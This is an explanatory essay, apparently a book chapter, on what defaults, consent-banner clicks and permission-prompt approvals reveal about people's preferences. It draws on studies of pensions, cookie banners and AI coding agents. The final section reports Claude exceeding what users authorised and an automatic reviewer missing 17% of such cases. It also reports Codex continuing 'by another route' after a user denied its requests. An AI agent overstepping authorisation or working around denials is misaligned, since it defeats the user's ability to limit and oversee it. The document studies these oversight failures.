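This estimate also assumes that the new controls don't change what customers want and don't make anyone more likely to follow the default. It needs a lot of data because it relies on small differences between four percentages. With 1,000 customers in each of the four groups, the 25% estimate would have a standard error of nearly 9 points. If the new controls had made only a few more customers consistent, the estimate could be badly biased as well as imprecise.

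### A pension plan under two defaults

Goldin and Reck tried their method on data from Madrian and Shea's *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), which studied the pension plan of a large American health care and insurance firm. In April 1998 the firm switched from opt-in to opt-out, enrolling new employees automatically at 3% of salary. Under both systems it added 50 cents to every dollar an employee saved, up to 6% of salary.

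Of the employees hired under opt-in, 49.1% enrolled, compared with 85.9% of those hired under opt-out. So 49.1% would enrol under either default and 14.1% would stay out under either, which means 63.2% of employees would choose consistently. Of these consistent employees, 77.7% (49.1/63.2) wanted to enrol, with a standard error of 0.6 percentage points.

The remaining 36.8% followed the default, and the estimate for the whole workforce depends on what they wanted. Goldin and Reck calculate this estimate under several further assumptions.

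| Assumption about employees | Want to enrol, among those who follow the default | Want to enrol, among all employees |
|---|---|---|
| The first three assumptions only, so some employees may defy the default | 0–100% | 35.0–100% |
| All four assumptions | 0–100% | 49.1–85.9% |
| Also, those who follow the default want to enrol no more often than consistent choosers | 0–77.7% | 49.1–77.7% |
| Also, both kinds want to enrol equally often | 77.7% | 77.7% |
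| Also, both kinds want to enrol equally often if they share the same pay band, age band, sex and race | 70.9% | 75.0% |
| Also, employees leave the default only if enough is at stake | 56.1% | 69.2% |

The assumption that consistent choosers and employees who followed the default want the same thing looks doubtful here. In groups where more employees chose consistently, a larger share of the consistent choosers wanted to enrol. Employees earning over $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to choose consistently than those earning under $20,000, and the consistent choosers among them were about 41 points more likely to want a pension than those in the lower-paid group. Employees who followed the default were therefore probably less keen to enrol than consistent choosers, so the share of the whole workforce that wanted to enrol was probably below 77.7%.

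The 69.2% estimate comes from a model of switching costs in which everyone in a demographic group faces the same cost and the benefits of enrolling follow a bell curve. In this model, people who keep whichever default they are given have little to gain or lose by enrolling, so their preferences split more evenly than those of people with a lot at stake. The 75.0% estimate assumes instead that, within a demographic group, whether someone follows the default is unrelated to what she wants.

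We can also check some of the four main assumptions. Employees hired before and after the switch had similar characteristics, which suggests the two cohorts were comparable. Enrolment was higher under opt-out in every demographic group, as we would expect if nobody defied the default, though a group could still contain a few defiers.

It is harder to be sure that the default didn't change what employees wanted. *The Power of Suggestion* attributes default behaviour partly to employees taking the default as investment advice, which can change what someone wants. Goldin and Reck reply that employees who were not enrolled automatically didn't move their contributions to the 3% rate, as they might have if they thought the firm was recommending it. This is reasonable evidence that employees didn't take the rate as advice, but they could still have concluded from automatic enrolment that joining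 was sensible.

Another finding suggests that the estimated preferences reflect real differences between employees. Across demographic groups, the share who wanted to enrol closely tracked the share still at the firm after two years, when employees gained the right to keep the firm's contributions. Someone who expects to leave before then has less reason to enrol. But the groups least keen to enrol were young and poorly paid, and Goldin and Reck acknowledge that these employees may also be more prone to present bias.

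### What a choice model infers from the same data

The choice formula gives quite different answers to the privacy example, depending on which data a learner has. With b = 1, a learner that sees only the opt-out choices computes a utility difference of ln(65/35), or +0.62, in favour of sharing. One that sees only the opt-in choices gets ln(40/60), or −0.41. A learner that sees both can add a term d for the pull of the default:

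- under opt-out, u + d = 0.62
- under opt-in, u − d = −0.41

Adding the equations and halving gives u = 0.11, and subtracting them and halving gives d = 0.51. In the model, the default now accounts for most of the opt-out result, and the estimated preference for sharing is only slight.

With one default, the learner has one equation and two unknowns, u and the default effect d. If 65% of customers share under opt-out, the learner can infer only that u + d is about 0.62. That fits a u of 0.62 with no default effect, a u of 0 with a d of 0.62, or a u of −1, which would mean that customers are strongly against sharing, with a d of 1.62. Another million customers under the same default would make the estimate of the sum more precise, but u would still not be identifiable, because the data can't separate it from d.

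If all Copilot users have sharing switched on by default, GitHub could use their settings alone to put an upper bound on the proportion who want sharing, since those who turn it off presumably don't, but it couldn't set a lower bound.

Adding a default term also means assuming that the default shifts everyone's utility by the same amount, an assumption Goldin and Reck's formula doesn't require. With it, the model can give a figure for the whole population, including those who follow the default. In the privacy example, a u of 0.11 implies that 53% want sharing, which happens to match the figure for consistent choosers. In the pension data, the same calculation gives a u of 0.89, or 71% wanting to enrol. That is well below the 77.7% for consistent choosers, but close to the 69.2% from the model in which people leave a default only if enough is at stake, which has the same basic idea.

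The simplified privacy controls show how this can go wrong. With 45% sharing under opt-in and 50% under opt-out, the learner infers a u of −0.10. The inferred preference has changed sign even though, by assumption, customers want exactly what they wanted before. The default evidently doesn't affect everyone equally in this example, and data from the old controls alone would not reveal the problem.

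### Leaving some preferences open

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose a more cautious rule. Roughly, one option is better for a person than another only if she never chooses the second when the first is available. If the developer would share her data under opt-out and refuse under opt-in, neither option is better by this rule. Her choices therefore give clear guidance only where they agree.

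The rule has to distinguish the options from the circumstances of the choice. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would change if somebody else made the decision. If a planner has to give someone a red or a green car, the colour is the same whoever chooses, so it is a feature of the car. The time at which the person herself chooses loses its original meaning once the planner is choosing, so it is a circumstance. They treat the prominence of a default as a circumstance too. This suits the assistant deciding for the developer, since the default on her settings page affected how she chose but isn't part of what she will get.

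Goldin and Reck object that the rule is hard to apply because companies usually see each person under only one default and can't tell whose choices would conflict. They also point out that it gives no information about people who follow the default, who are the ones affected when a company changes it. Their own method can put limits on what those people want as a group, but it needs stronger assumptions, and the assistant can't use it to identify which of them would prefer to share.

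The disagreement is partly about what a preference is. Goldin and Reck think of it as whatever best serves a person's own objectives, so someone who follows the default can have a preference that her choices don't reveal. Bernheim and Rangel respect choices for their own sake, without claiming that they reveal anything deeper. On their view, if a person's choices conflict, there may be no further preference to find.

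Bernheim and Rangel do allow an analyst to set aside some choices, for instance if the situation confused or manipulated the person. If the company had hidden the opt-out link, an analyst could ignore choices made under opt-out and rely on those made under opt-in. Everyone who follows the default would then count as refusing, and the share wanting data sharing would be 40%. This removes the ambiguity, but the analyst has to justify discarding those choices on other grounds, because the choices themselves don't show which default was fair.

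For pensions, too, Bernheim and colleagues found that the best default rate, and how much ambiguity remained about employees' welfare, depended partly on which choices they counted as relevant, and also on the penalties for employees who didn't make an active choice. They still found fairly robust reasons to favour certain default rates. An employer may therefore be able to pick a sensible default without settling what each employee wants. The assistant has a harder job, because it must decide for one particular developer.

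### Where the method fails

Some people make a considered choice but appear to have just followed the default. Suppose the developer suspects that she would dislike data sharing. If sharing is on by default, she opens the settings page, reads about it, decides it is worthwhile and leaves it on. If it is off by default, she leaves it off without looking into it. Her setting changes with the default, so the method treats her as inconsistent, even though she made an informed choice to share in one of the two cases. Goldin and Reck note that this can't be corrected unless someone can observe who chose actively. Software companies sometimes can, by recording who opened the page, although opening it doesn't prove that a person read it.

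The formula also doesn't measure how strongly people feel. Goldin and Reck show how to do this by varying a price along with the default. The company could offer discounts of different sizes to customers who share, and apply the method at each discount to find how many would want to share. It could then estimate, in money, how much switching the default would help or harm the people who follow it. But this requires many more groups of customers, as well as assumptions about how the default affects people with stronger and weaker preferences.

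The method fails most seriously when people make the same mistake under both defaults. Goldin and Reck give the example of choosing between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. Suppose a person can have $80 now or $100 in a year. In her long-run judgement, a year's delay reduces the value of money by 5%, so the $100 is worth $95 to her. But present bias makes her multiply the value of any future payment by a further 0.7, which reduces the $95 to $66.50. She takes the $80 whichever payment is the default, so the method classifies her as a consistent chooser who prefers the $80.

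False beliefs cause the same problem. Suppose that, of the 40% of customers who share under either default, 15 percentage points share only because they wrongly think their private files are exempt. The formula still gives 53% as the proportion of consistent choosers who want to share. If those customers would refuse once they knew the truth, the figure would be 25/75, or 33%. The share of all customers who want sharing would then lie between 25% and 50%, so even the original limits of 40% and 65% could be wrong.

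Randomising the default can't reveal this mistake, because the mistaken customers share in both groups. The company would also have to tell a random half of each group that private files are included. It could then apply the formula separately to the customers it had told.

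## What does a click on a consent banner show?

A setting left at its default may mean only that nobody looked at it. A click on "Accept all" shows that somebody acted, so it seems like better evidence of what they want. Consent banners on European websites have provided a large-scale test of this idea since May 2018, when the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect. The GDPR and an older directive on electronic privacy require sites to ask before storing cookies they don't strictly need. Cookies are small files that let a site, or the advertisers it works with, recognise a visitor later.

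Suppose the developer clicks "Accept all" on a software firm's documentation pages. The firm needs to know whether it now has permission to track her. Her AI assistant, which will have to answer the next such request for her, has to predict whether she wants to be tracked. Permission and preference can each exist without the other. A tenant who signs a lease unread must normally keep to it, even if she would have refused it had she read it. A visitor who likes personalised ads, and so leaves a pre-ticked consent box alone, has not validly consented under EU law, even though she got what she wanted. Training a preference learner on a company's consent log therefore treats a record of permissions, some of them doubtful, as a record of what people want.

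### How far the interface moves the answer

For *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), Utz, Degeling and colleagues showed different consent notices to 82,890 visitors to a German shopping website over four months. Their first experiment varied where the same notice appeared on the screen. 37% of visitors clicked something on it when it sat in the bottom left corner, compared with 3% when it was a thin bar across the top. The corner notice tended to cover the text people had come to read, while the bar mostly covered the site's logo and header, so visitors probably made many of the extra clicks just to get rid of the notice.

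Their second experiment varied the number of choices and whether the boxes started out ticked. With every box unticked, fewer than 0.1% of visitors allowed cookies for all purposes. That share mostly reflects how little people will do on a page they are about to leave. Before the study, about 85% of the site's visitors stayed for less than ten seconds. The notice did not block the page, and accepting everything meant ticking four boxes and pressing "Submit". Putting the share into the choice formula with b = 1 gives a utility difference of about −6.9, which would wrongly imply an extraordinary aversion to cookies.

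In a field experiment with 40 people, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020, *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*) tested how consent changes when refusal is harder to find. Removing the opt-out button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, while putting more detailed controls there lowered it by 8 to 20 points. The sample was small, but a much larger experiment has since found an effect in the same direction.

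For *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) paid 563 American Chrome users to install an extension that displayed the researchers' own cookie banners. When a participant reached a new website, the extension picked one of six designs at random and passed the person's answer on to the site where it could. Participants first visited 20 assigned websites and then browsed as usual for a week. The neutral design showed "Accept all", "Reject all" and "Cookie settings" together, with an X in the corner to close the banner. Two other designs moved either "Accept all" or "Reject all" into the settings menu.

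The table applies the researchers' estimated effects to the neutral banner's rates during the week of ordinary browsing. The last column shows what can be inferred from the answers that accepted or rejected everything, using the choice formula with b = 1.

| Banner | Accept all | Reject all | Accept some | Close | Inferred utility of accepting over rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All options visible | 61% | 14% | 3% | 22% | +1.5 |
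| "Reject all" in the settings menu | 66% | 5% | 5% | 24% | +2.7 |
| "Accept all" in the settings menu | 18% | 23% | 7% | 52% | −0.2 |

Since the extension assigned the designs at random, people in all three rows wanted the same things on average. One extra step reversed the inferred preference. Colour and order had much less effect. Moving "Accept all" to the top raised acceptance by 3.8 points, and also greying out the other buttons added nothing. Any judgment of how far to trust a banner should start with the number of clicks each answer takes.

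Goldin and Reck's formula gives a rough idea of what we can still learn about people's preferences from these choices. About 18% of answers were acceptances even when accepting took extra clicks, and 5% were rejections even when rejecting did. If we treat these as the consistent choices, around four in five of them favour cookies, but they make up only 23% of all answers. Across everybody, the share who prefer to accept could be anywhere from 18% to 95%. Applying the formula here is a stretch because it assumes two options and not four, but the result shows how much the 61% depends on the neutral banner being neutral.

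The choices of people who closed the banner are the hardest to interpret. When Farronato and colleagues asked participants what closing it does, 52% thought it meant rejecting cookies and 22% thought it meant accepting them. American websites normally keep collecting data after a visitor closes the banner, so many who believed they had refused would have shared their data. After allowing for these beliefs, the researchers estimate that 62% of users meant to accept while browsing and 30% meant to reject, about twice the share who clicked "Reject all" on the neutral banner. Regulators in Italy and Sweden treat closing the banner as indecision, while those in France and Luxembourg treat it as refusal.

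People who let researchers watch their browsing for $7.50 may care unusually little about privacy. Few dropped out when asked to take part, since 877 of the 917 eligible people agreed, but people who sign up for paid online studies may already care less about privacy than most. *Designing Consent* (Lin, 2026), a later version of the same paper, reports that privacy attitudes were similar in a separate American sample and a European one. This helps address the concern, but it compares stated attitudes rather than clicks.

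Manipulative interfaces also sway people when money is involved. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, offered a large, representative sample of American adults a plan to protect them from identity theft. With plain "accept" and "decline" buttons, 11% accepted. With mild dark patterns, such as a "recommended" label on one button and a vague "other options" on the other, 26% did. With an aggressive version, which also made people sit through several screens before they could refuse, 42% did. Participants believed their own money was at stake, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, although the researchers never took any. The price of the plan made little difference. The aggressive version made people angry but the mild one mostly didn't, so a company that relies on complaints to detect unreliable consent data would miss the mild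 patterns, even though they more than doubled acceptance.

### Clicking without reading

Hardly anybody reads what they accept. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) followed the browsing of 48,154 visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. One or two in every thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018) had 543 students sign up for a made-up social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, which would have taken around half an hour to read. Those who opened it spent 73 seconds on it on average. Nearly all the students agreed to the terms of service, and 98% missed a clause promising their first-born child as payment.

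Accepting terms without reading them is often sensible. Reading them all would take up a good part of one's life, and a reputable company is unlikely to enforce an outrageous clause. When Farronato and colleagues asked people why they had accepted cookies, the most common reason was that they trusted the website (39%), followed by convenience (22%) and wanting the site to work properly (18%). Participants were also more likely to accept cookies on sites they had heard of, and more likely still on sites they normally visit. So when a developer accepts a software firm's terms, the click may show trust in the firm, which a learner would be wrong to record as a wish for whatever the terms contain.

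People can also click without any judgement about the site. Böhme and Köpsell (2010) varied the wording and buttons of a consent dialog shown to some 80,000 users of an online privacy tool, who presumably cared about privacy more than most. Users agreed more readily when the dialog looked like a software licence agreement. Polite phrasing reduced agreement, as did buttons that made clear the choice was voluntary. Böhme and Köpsell also recorded how quickly people answered and whether they opened the help text. They concluded that many people, after years of having to accept dialogs before a program would run, accepted similar-looking ones out of habit. The same habit may well affect people who approve AI agents' actions all day.

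It is harder to show that more requests make people more careless. Farronato and colleagues tested this by showing half of their participants a banner at most once every ten minutes and the other half at most once every hour. The first group saw banners on 53% of the websites they visited and the second group on 30%, but the two groups made much the same choices. However, most participants had probably seen plenty of cookie banners before the study, and a few dozen more in one week may not have added much to the fatigue they already had.

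The share of banners that people closed without answering rose by nearly 2 percentage points with each day of the study. The researchers think participants were most likely losing interest in the study, and the data don't rule this out. If the cause was fatigue, people responded to it by closing the banner, which the X made easy. On a website with no X and one bright button, a tired visitor would probably press the button, and recorded consent would rise.

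### Do 90% click yes while 3% want tracking?

The most extreme figures for the gap between what people click and what they want come from *Kill the Cookie Banner!*, a campaign by European civil society groups including the Austrian privacy organisation noyb. According to the campaign, misleading banners get up to 90% of people to say yes, though only around 3% want to be tracked online. Its home page gives no source for either number. noyb used the same figures in 2021 and credited the 3% to industry statistics.

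The 90% figure is plausible as a maximum. Quantcast, an advertising company that supplies consent banners, advertised an average consent rate of over 90% in 2018. In the experiment by Farronato and colleagues, 66% of all answers were acceptances when "Reject all" was in the settings menu. Leaving out everyone who closed the banner or chose particular cookies raises the rate to 66 out of 71, or 93%. The same calculation gives 81% for the neutral banner.

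The 3% is much more doubtful, at least as a measure of what people would choose. On the neutral banner, 61% of answers accepted all cookies, although the banner also showed a "Reject all" button. Some of those clicks came from people in a hurry, but even without the 22% who said they had accepted for convenience, nearly half of the answers would still be acceptances.

Part of the gap may come from the word "tracking", which describes only part of the bundle a visitor accepts by clicking "Accept all". Suppose a visitor values a site that remembers her settings at +3 and dislikes targeted advertising at −2. The bundle is worth +1 to her, so she accepts it, and she can still truthfully say that she doesn't want advertisers to track her. Farronato and colleagues found a little evidence for this pattern. Among people who chose individual kinds of cookies, 83% allowed those for preferences and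 functionality, and 7% allowed those for advertising. Such choices were rare, and the people who made them are probably pickier than other visitors, so the 7% figure can't be applied to everyone. Still, the result suggests that a learner should be slow to infer from a click on "Accept all" that someone wants ads.

A common reply to the campaign's side is that surveys overstate concern about privacy, because people can say they care without giving anything up. The cookie experiment gives this some support. People who said they valued privacy highly were 7 points more likely to reject all cookies, but not measurably less likely to accept them all. Yet a click on a banner isn't a considered purchase either. The person saves a few seconds now and never sees a bill for any harm from the privacy she gives up.

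A fairer test would put a visible price on privacy. Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013) did this with gift cards given to shoppers in a mall. Some shoppers first received an anonymous $10 card and could swap it for a $12 card, but the researchers would link purchases on the $12 card to the shopper's name. In this group, 52% kept the anonymous card. Other shoppers received the $12 card first, and only about 10% of them gave up the extra $2 for anonymity.

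So a real price did not remove the default effect. Goldin and Reck's formula implies that 58% of the shoppers were consistent choosers, and that 17% of those wanted anonymity at that price. The share among all the shoppers could be anywhere from 10% to 52%. Someone could quote the 52% to show that people care about privacy, or the 10% to show that they don't.

### What the law asks of a click

Courts and legislators have had to decide which clicks count as permission, and their conditions are a useful first filter for a preference learner. The GDPR requires consent to be "freely given", specific, informed, unambiguous and expressed through a clear affirmative act.

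Because consent requires an act, leaving a default untouched does not count. In the 2019 Planet49 case, the EU's Court of Justice considered an online lottery whose entry form had a pre-ticked box allowing cookies. The Court held that leaving the tick in place was not consent, partly because nobody could establish objectively whether a person who hadn't unticked the box had agreed. She might not have read the text beside it or even noticed the box. The sixty developers who never opened the settings page pose the same difficulty.

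Consent is freely given only if the person had a real chance to refuse. *Cookiescanner* (2023) mentions a €150 million fine against Google over a notice that showed the option to refuse only after a further click. Consent must also be specific to a purpose, so a single click that covers several purposes is suspect.

Several US states have a similar rule. Under California's privacy law, agreement that a company obtains through dark patterns does not count as consent, and Colorado and Connecticut have comparable provisions. Under California's regulations, an interface's effect can make it a dark pattern even if its designer did not intend that effect, and the more private option must not take more steps than the less private one. But the rule matters only where the law requires consent, and companies in California may sell most adults' data until those adults opt out.

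A learner that applied these tests would have to discard most of its data. Nouwens and colleagues examined notices from the five most popular consent tools on the top 10,000 British websites and found that 11.8% met minimal requirements drawn from European law. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) describes a manual check of 300 news websites, 297 of which used dark patterns.

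The learner can still use refusals from unfair banners. An acceptance on such a banner is weak evidence of what the user wants, because the interface steered her towards it. A user who opened the settings menu to find "Reject all" acted against that pressure, so her refusal is stronger evidence than a refusal on a neutral banner would be.

A click can also pass the legal test and still be poor evidence of what the visitor wants. In practice, consent counts as informed if the company supplied the information, but the studies of unread terms show that this is little evidence that anyone read it. Even on a fair banner, a visitor can press "Accept all" within a second, out of habit. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* concludes that the law should rely less on consent and add rules that protect people even if they agree to everything. This may be good policy for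 permission, but it doesn't help a preference learner infer what those people want.

In October 2026, the EU's member states backed a rule that would let companies develop AI on personal data without consent, by relying on their own "legitimate interest" (KIberblick, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). If the rule becomes law, a company could be entitled to train on a user's data without any evidence that she wants it to.

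### Would one setting be better evidence than hundreds of clicks?

The same legislative package, the Digital Omnibus, originally included a plan to get rid of most cookie banners. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding two articles to the GDPR. According to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026), Article 88a would have let people refuse with one click and barred a site from asking again for six months. Article 88b would have required websites, except news media, to obey an automatic signal from the visitor's browser or operating system. People could then have set their preferences once, including different ones for particular sites.

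The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, took Article 88b out of its draft on 18 June 2026. In September, nineteen organisations, companies and academics asked for it to be restored, pointing out in noyb's *Open Letter* that California and many other US states already make such signals binding. The position the Council agreed on 21 October still leaves out both articles and makes a site wait four months after a refusal before it asks again, according to Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. None of this is law yet, and the signal could still return when the Council negotiates with the European Parliament. Those negotiations can start only after Parliament settles its own position, which KIberblick expects in February 2027.

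How long a site waits before asking again affects how strongly an acceptance indicates that the visitor wants tracking. Suppose a visitor doesn't want tracking but accepts by accident or impatience one time in ten, and the site stops asking once she accepts. If it asks every month, there is a 72% chance that she will accept within a year (1 − 0.9^12). The chance falls to 27% if it asks every four months and 19% if it asks every six months. A site that keeps asking people who refuse, and stops when they accept, will eventually get agreement from almost anybody.

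Farronato and colleagues estimate the cost of consent banners to users. People spent 7.3 seconds on a neutral banner and visited 53 websites a week. If every site had a banner and an hour were worth $36, banners would cost each user about $4 a week. In their model, a user gains $0.60 a week if the best possible banner replaces the usual American one, and $4.60 if a single browser-level choice does. Most of the $4.60 comes from saved time, and people who strongly dislike tracking gain the most.

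These dollar figures are based on the assumption that clicks on the neutral banner reflect what people value, which is in doubt. The paper's description of the model also swaps the share of survey respondents who thought closing a banner meant accepting with the share who thought it meant rejecting. If the calculations contain the same error, correcting it would change the comparison between banners, but most of the time saving would remain.

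Hundreds of clicks on consent banners may give a preference learner very little independent information, which is the main reason to use a single choice instead. Suppose someone who wants tracking accepts an obstructive banner 95% of the time, and someone who doesn't want it still accepts 80% of the time. One acceptance then favours the first explanation by 95 to 80, or about 1.2 to 1. A learner that treats 50 acceptances as independent raises this ratio to the 50th power and gets over 5,000 to 1. But if all 50 clicks come from one habit of pressing the bright button, the ratio is still about 1.2 to 1. Now suppose a browser asks the same person once, with two equal buttons, and that 90% of people who want tracking say yes, against 15% of those who don't. If she says yes, that answer favours the first explanation by 6 to 1, so it is stronger evidence than the 50 habitual clicks together.

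Real people fall somewhere between independence and pure habit. On the neutral banner, 31% of participants in the cookie experiment gave different answers on different websites, and people were more reluctant to accept on adult, political and government sites. A single setting would lose these distinctions unless it allowed exceptions, but it probably wouldn't lose much, because acceptance rates varied more than five times as much between people as between websites. When asked directly, 62% of participants preferred a browser-level tool and 13% preferred to answer site by site.

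A browser setting can also have a default, which raises the same problem. Some browsers adopted an earlier signal, Do Not Track, more than fifteen years ago. In 2012 Microsoft announced that a new version of its browser would send it by default, and advertisers argued that they could ignore a signal that no longer showed a choice. They had other reasons to want to ignore it, but they were right that a signal sent by default doesn't show what the user chose. Colorado's rules address this by rejecting an opt-out signal that comes switched on in a pre-installed browser but accepting one from a privacy tool that the person chose to install.

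The signal also has to carry enough detail. Global Privacy Control, which several US states enforce, has a single value, whereas a European alternative lets people agree to particular purposes and companies (Rijo, 2026, *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix Google lobbied out*). If the developer has answered a plain question about advertising in her browser, her assistant can reasonably refuse advertising cookies for her. But that answer doesn't cover whether she would let GitHub train a model on her code, which nobody has asked her.

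## What do approvals given to AI agents show?

The developer's coding agent asks her for permission all day. An AI agent can use software tools to edit files, run commands or send messages, and many agents show a permission prompt before a risky action. The prompt describes the action, and the agent waits for her to allow or deny it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked by default before running a command or changing a file.

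An agent that learned from a user's answers to permission prompts could save her a lot of trouble. If she has let it run the project's tests forty times, she would probably like it to stop asking. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that users often have to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer they can barely inspect or control. They also reviewed 21 proposed alternatives. Five of these use context, such as the user's request, to predict what she would permit, and another uses her past decisions.

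A user's past decisions are a poor guide to her preferences if she made them without looking. Approval fatigue is consent fatigue in people who are repeatedly asked to approve an agent's actions. There is now some evidence of the extent of this fatigue.

### How often people say yes

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). With b = 1, the choice formula converts this rate to a utility difference of 3.5 in favour of whatever the agent proposes. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks.

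A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. If an agent mostly proposes sensible commands, a perfectly careful user will approve most of them. Suppose a person considers each request with probability q and otherwise approves it automatically, and that she wouldn't want a share s of the requests. If she refuses only what she has considered and doesn't want, then

share of requests refused = q × s

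A 3% refusal rate fits a user who considers every request (q = 1) when 3% are unwanted. It also fits a user who considers about one request in seven (q = 0.136) when 22% are unwanted. So q can't be identified from the approval rate alone. In an earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the approval rate was 93%. Since then, Claude may have proposed better commands, or users may have paid less attention.

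If users reject only plans they don't want, the rejections also show that users consider at least 39% of plans, since q × s can't be larger than q.

Measuring q directly requires a request that people clearly shouldn't approve. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands, so the danger was usually visible in the text.

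Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these figures to explain why it was making the automatic reviewer the default for most subscribers, so it had an interest in showing that human review works badly. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and people probably look harder at a command that could destroy their own work. On the other hand, the testers knew about the evaluation, which may have made them more careful than usual. Some of the decline over a session could come from differences between testers, because people who click quickly get through more prompts.

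If Claude Code users had the same q as the testers, 22% of the requests they see would have to be unwanted. That seems high for a tool people choose to keep using, so ordinary users may well be more attentive than the testers. Still, many of them avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 62% had either used a mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in the bypass mode. Nearly half of active command-line users had written a standing rule for shell commands, often one broad enough to allow almost any command. A learner that treats every completed action as an approval would count many decisions these users never made.

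### What one approval is worth

The same simple model gives the value of a single approval. The developer approves every action she wants. She also approves an unwanted action if she doesn't consider it, which happens with probability 1 − q. An approval therefore changes the odds that she wanted the action as follows:

odds after the approval = odds before × 1 / (1 − q)

At q = 0.136, an approval multiplies the odds that she wanted the action by about 1.16. This raises a probability of 50% to 54%, and one of 95% to just under 96%. Nearly all of the learner's confidence therefore comes from the information it had about the action before the approval.

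| How likely the person is to consider the request (q) | An approval multiplies the odds by | A 50% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, as for testers after 50 or more prompts | 1.05 | 51% |
| 13.6%, as for all testers | 1.16 | 54% |
| 17%, as for testers early in a session | 1.20 | 55% |
| 39%, the minimum for Claude Code plans | 1.64 | 62% |
| 90%, for an imaginary careful reviewer | 10 | 91% |

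The plan figure is less reliable than it looks, because some users may reject a plan they broadly like in order to get a better version. Still, the table suggests that one approved plan could give a learner better evidence than several approved commands. A plan also covers more of what the developer cares about.

A refusal is much stronger evidence than an approval. In the simple model it proves that the developer doesn't want the action, because she refuses only after considering it and deciding against it. Real people also refuse by accident or because they are busy. Suppose the developer refuses 1% of the actions she wants and 13.6% of those she doesn't. A refusal is then 13.6 times as likely for an unwanted action as for a wanted one, so it raises a 50% chance that the action is unwanted to 93%. It would take about 19 independent approvals to cancel out that one refusal. The two-option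 choice formula misses this difference because it treats an approval and a refusal as equal and opposite evidence.

### Adding up a hundred approvals

A system may collect hundreds of approvals from the developer in a week, but it shouldn't treat them as independent, just as it shouldn't treat repeated clicks on consent banners that way. If she had a separate 13.6% chance of considering each request, a hundred approvals would multiply the odds by more than two million. If instead 13.6% of people consider every request and everyone else considers none, the same hundred approvals would multiply the odds by only 1.16.

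Anthropic's overall figure fits both accounts, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Planting a second would help distinguish them. Among testers who approved the first command, about 13.6% should stop the second if attention varies at random, and none should if the same testers always do the reading. The actual share is probably somewhere between the two. Approving one request may also make people more likely to approve the next, as the earlier work on consent dialogs suggested.

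The approvals may also be for different actions. If the developer has let her agent run tests ninety-nine times and push code to a shared repository once, the learner has one piece of evidence about pushing code. Automatic reviewers can also misjudge what a user has approved. Anthropic tried its reviewer on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user authorised, and the reviewer let 17% of them through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but mistaken something earlier in the session for permission. For example, a user might have asked Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change without mentioning that this could involve overwriting the project's history. In other cases the user had approved a similar action before, but according to the article, one approval doesn't establish a pattern.

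### Why people click "allow"

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they respond to these prompts, then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time.

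These figures are self-reported, and the real rates of carelessness are probably higher. The researchers recruited participants through professional contacts and social media, so the sample may also lean towards people with strong views about agents. The interviews are more useful here than the percentages because they show that many states of mind can produce the same click. One person had three hours to deliver some work and wasn't going to read anything. Another had worried about permissions at first, then stopped caring because the requests all looked alike. A third complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the point of using an agent.

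Some people had a better reason for not reading. They ran the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it could do little damage, and relied on that for protection. In the survey, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled environment. Such an approval can be sensible, but it mainly reflects trust in the sandbox. A developer might let an agent delete files there and be horrified if it treated this as permission to delete files on a live server.

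People can also misunderstand a request even after considering it. One interviewee approved an action, but the agent did something different from what they expected. In the survey, 62.6% said they sometimes doubted that agents were doing what they claimed. When a prompt is misleading, even a careful approval shows only that the person liked the action as described.

Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated clicks on "allow" shouldn't, by themselves, count as evidence that a person wants the system to make the same decision for them in future. This seems right, and it follows from both the arithmetic and the interviews. The practitioners have preferences that a learner could use. About three-quarters said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than other requests, so the developer's approval of a deletion may be worth more than her approval of a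 file search. But the same survey found that some people approve everything by default, and the log doesn't show who they are.

Refusals are also ambiguous. One interviewee denied several requests while debugging with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Eventually the agent stopped asking and continued by another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still within the limits they had tried to set. Denying a request to read a password file may mean that the agent mustn't read the file, or that it mustn't do anything that requires the password. A refusal is fairly strong evidence that the person didn't want the action, but it doesn't show how far the objection extends.

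### The same action under different prompts

If approvals reflected stable preferences, the design of the permission system shouldn't matter much. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 Americans who didn't work in software. They supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Of its 18 actions, 11 were needed for the tasks they had given it. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond those tasks.

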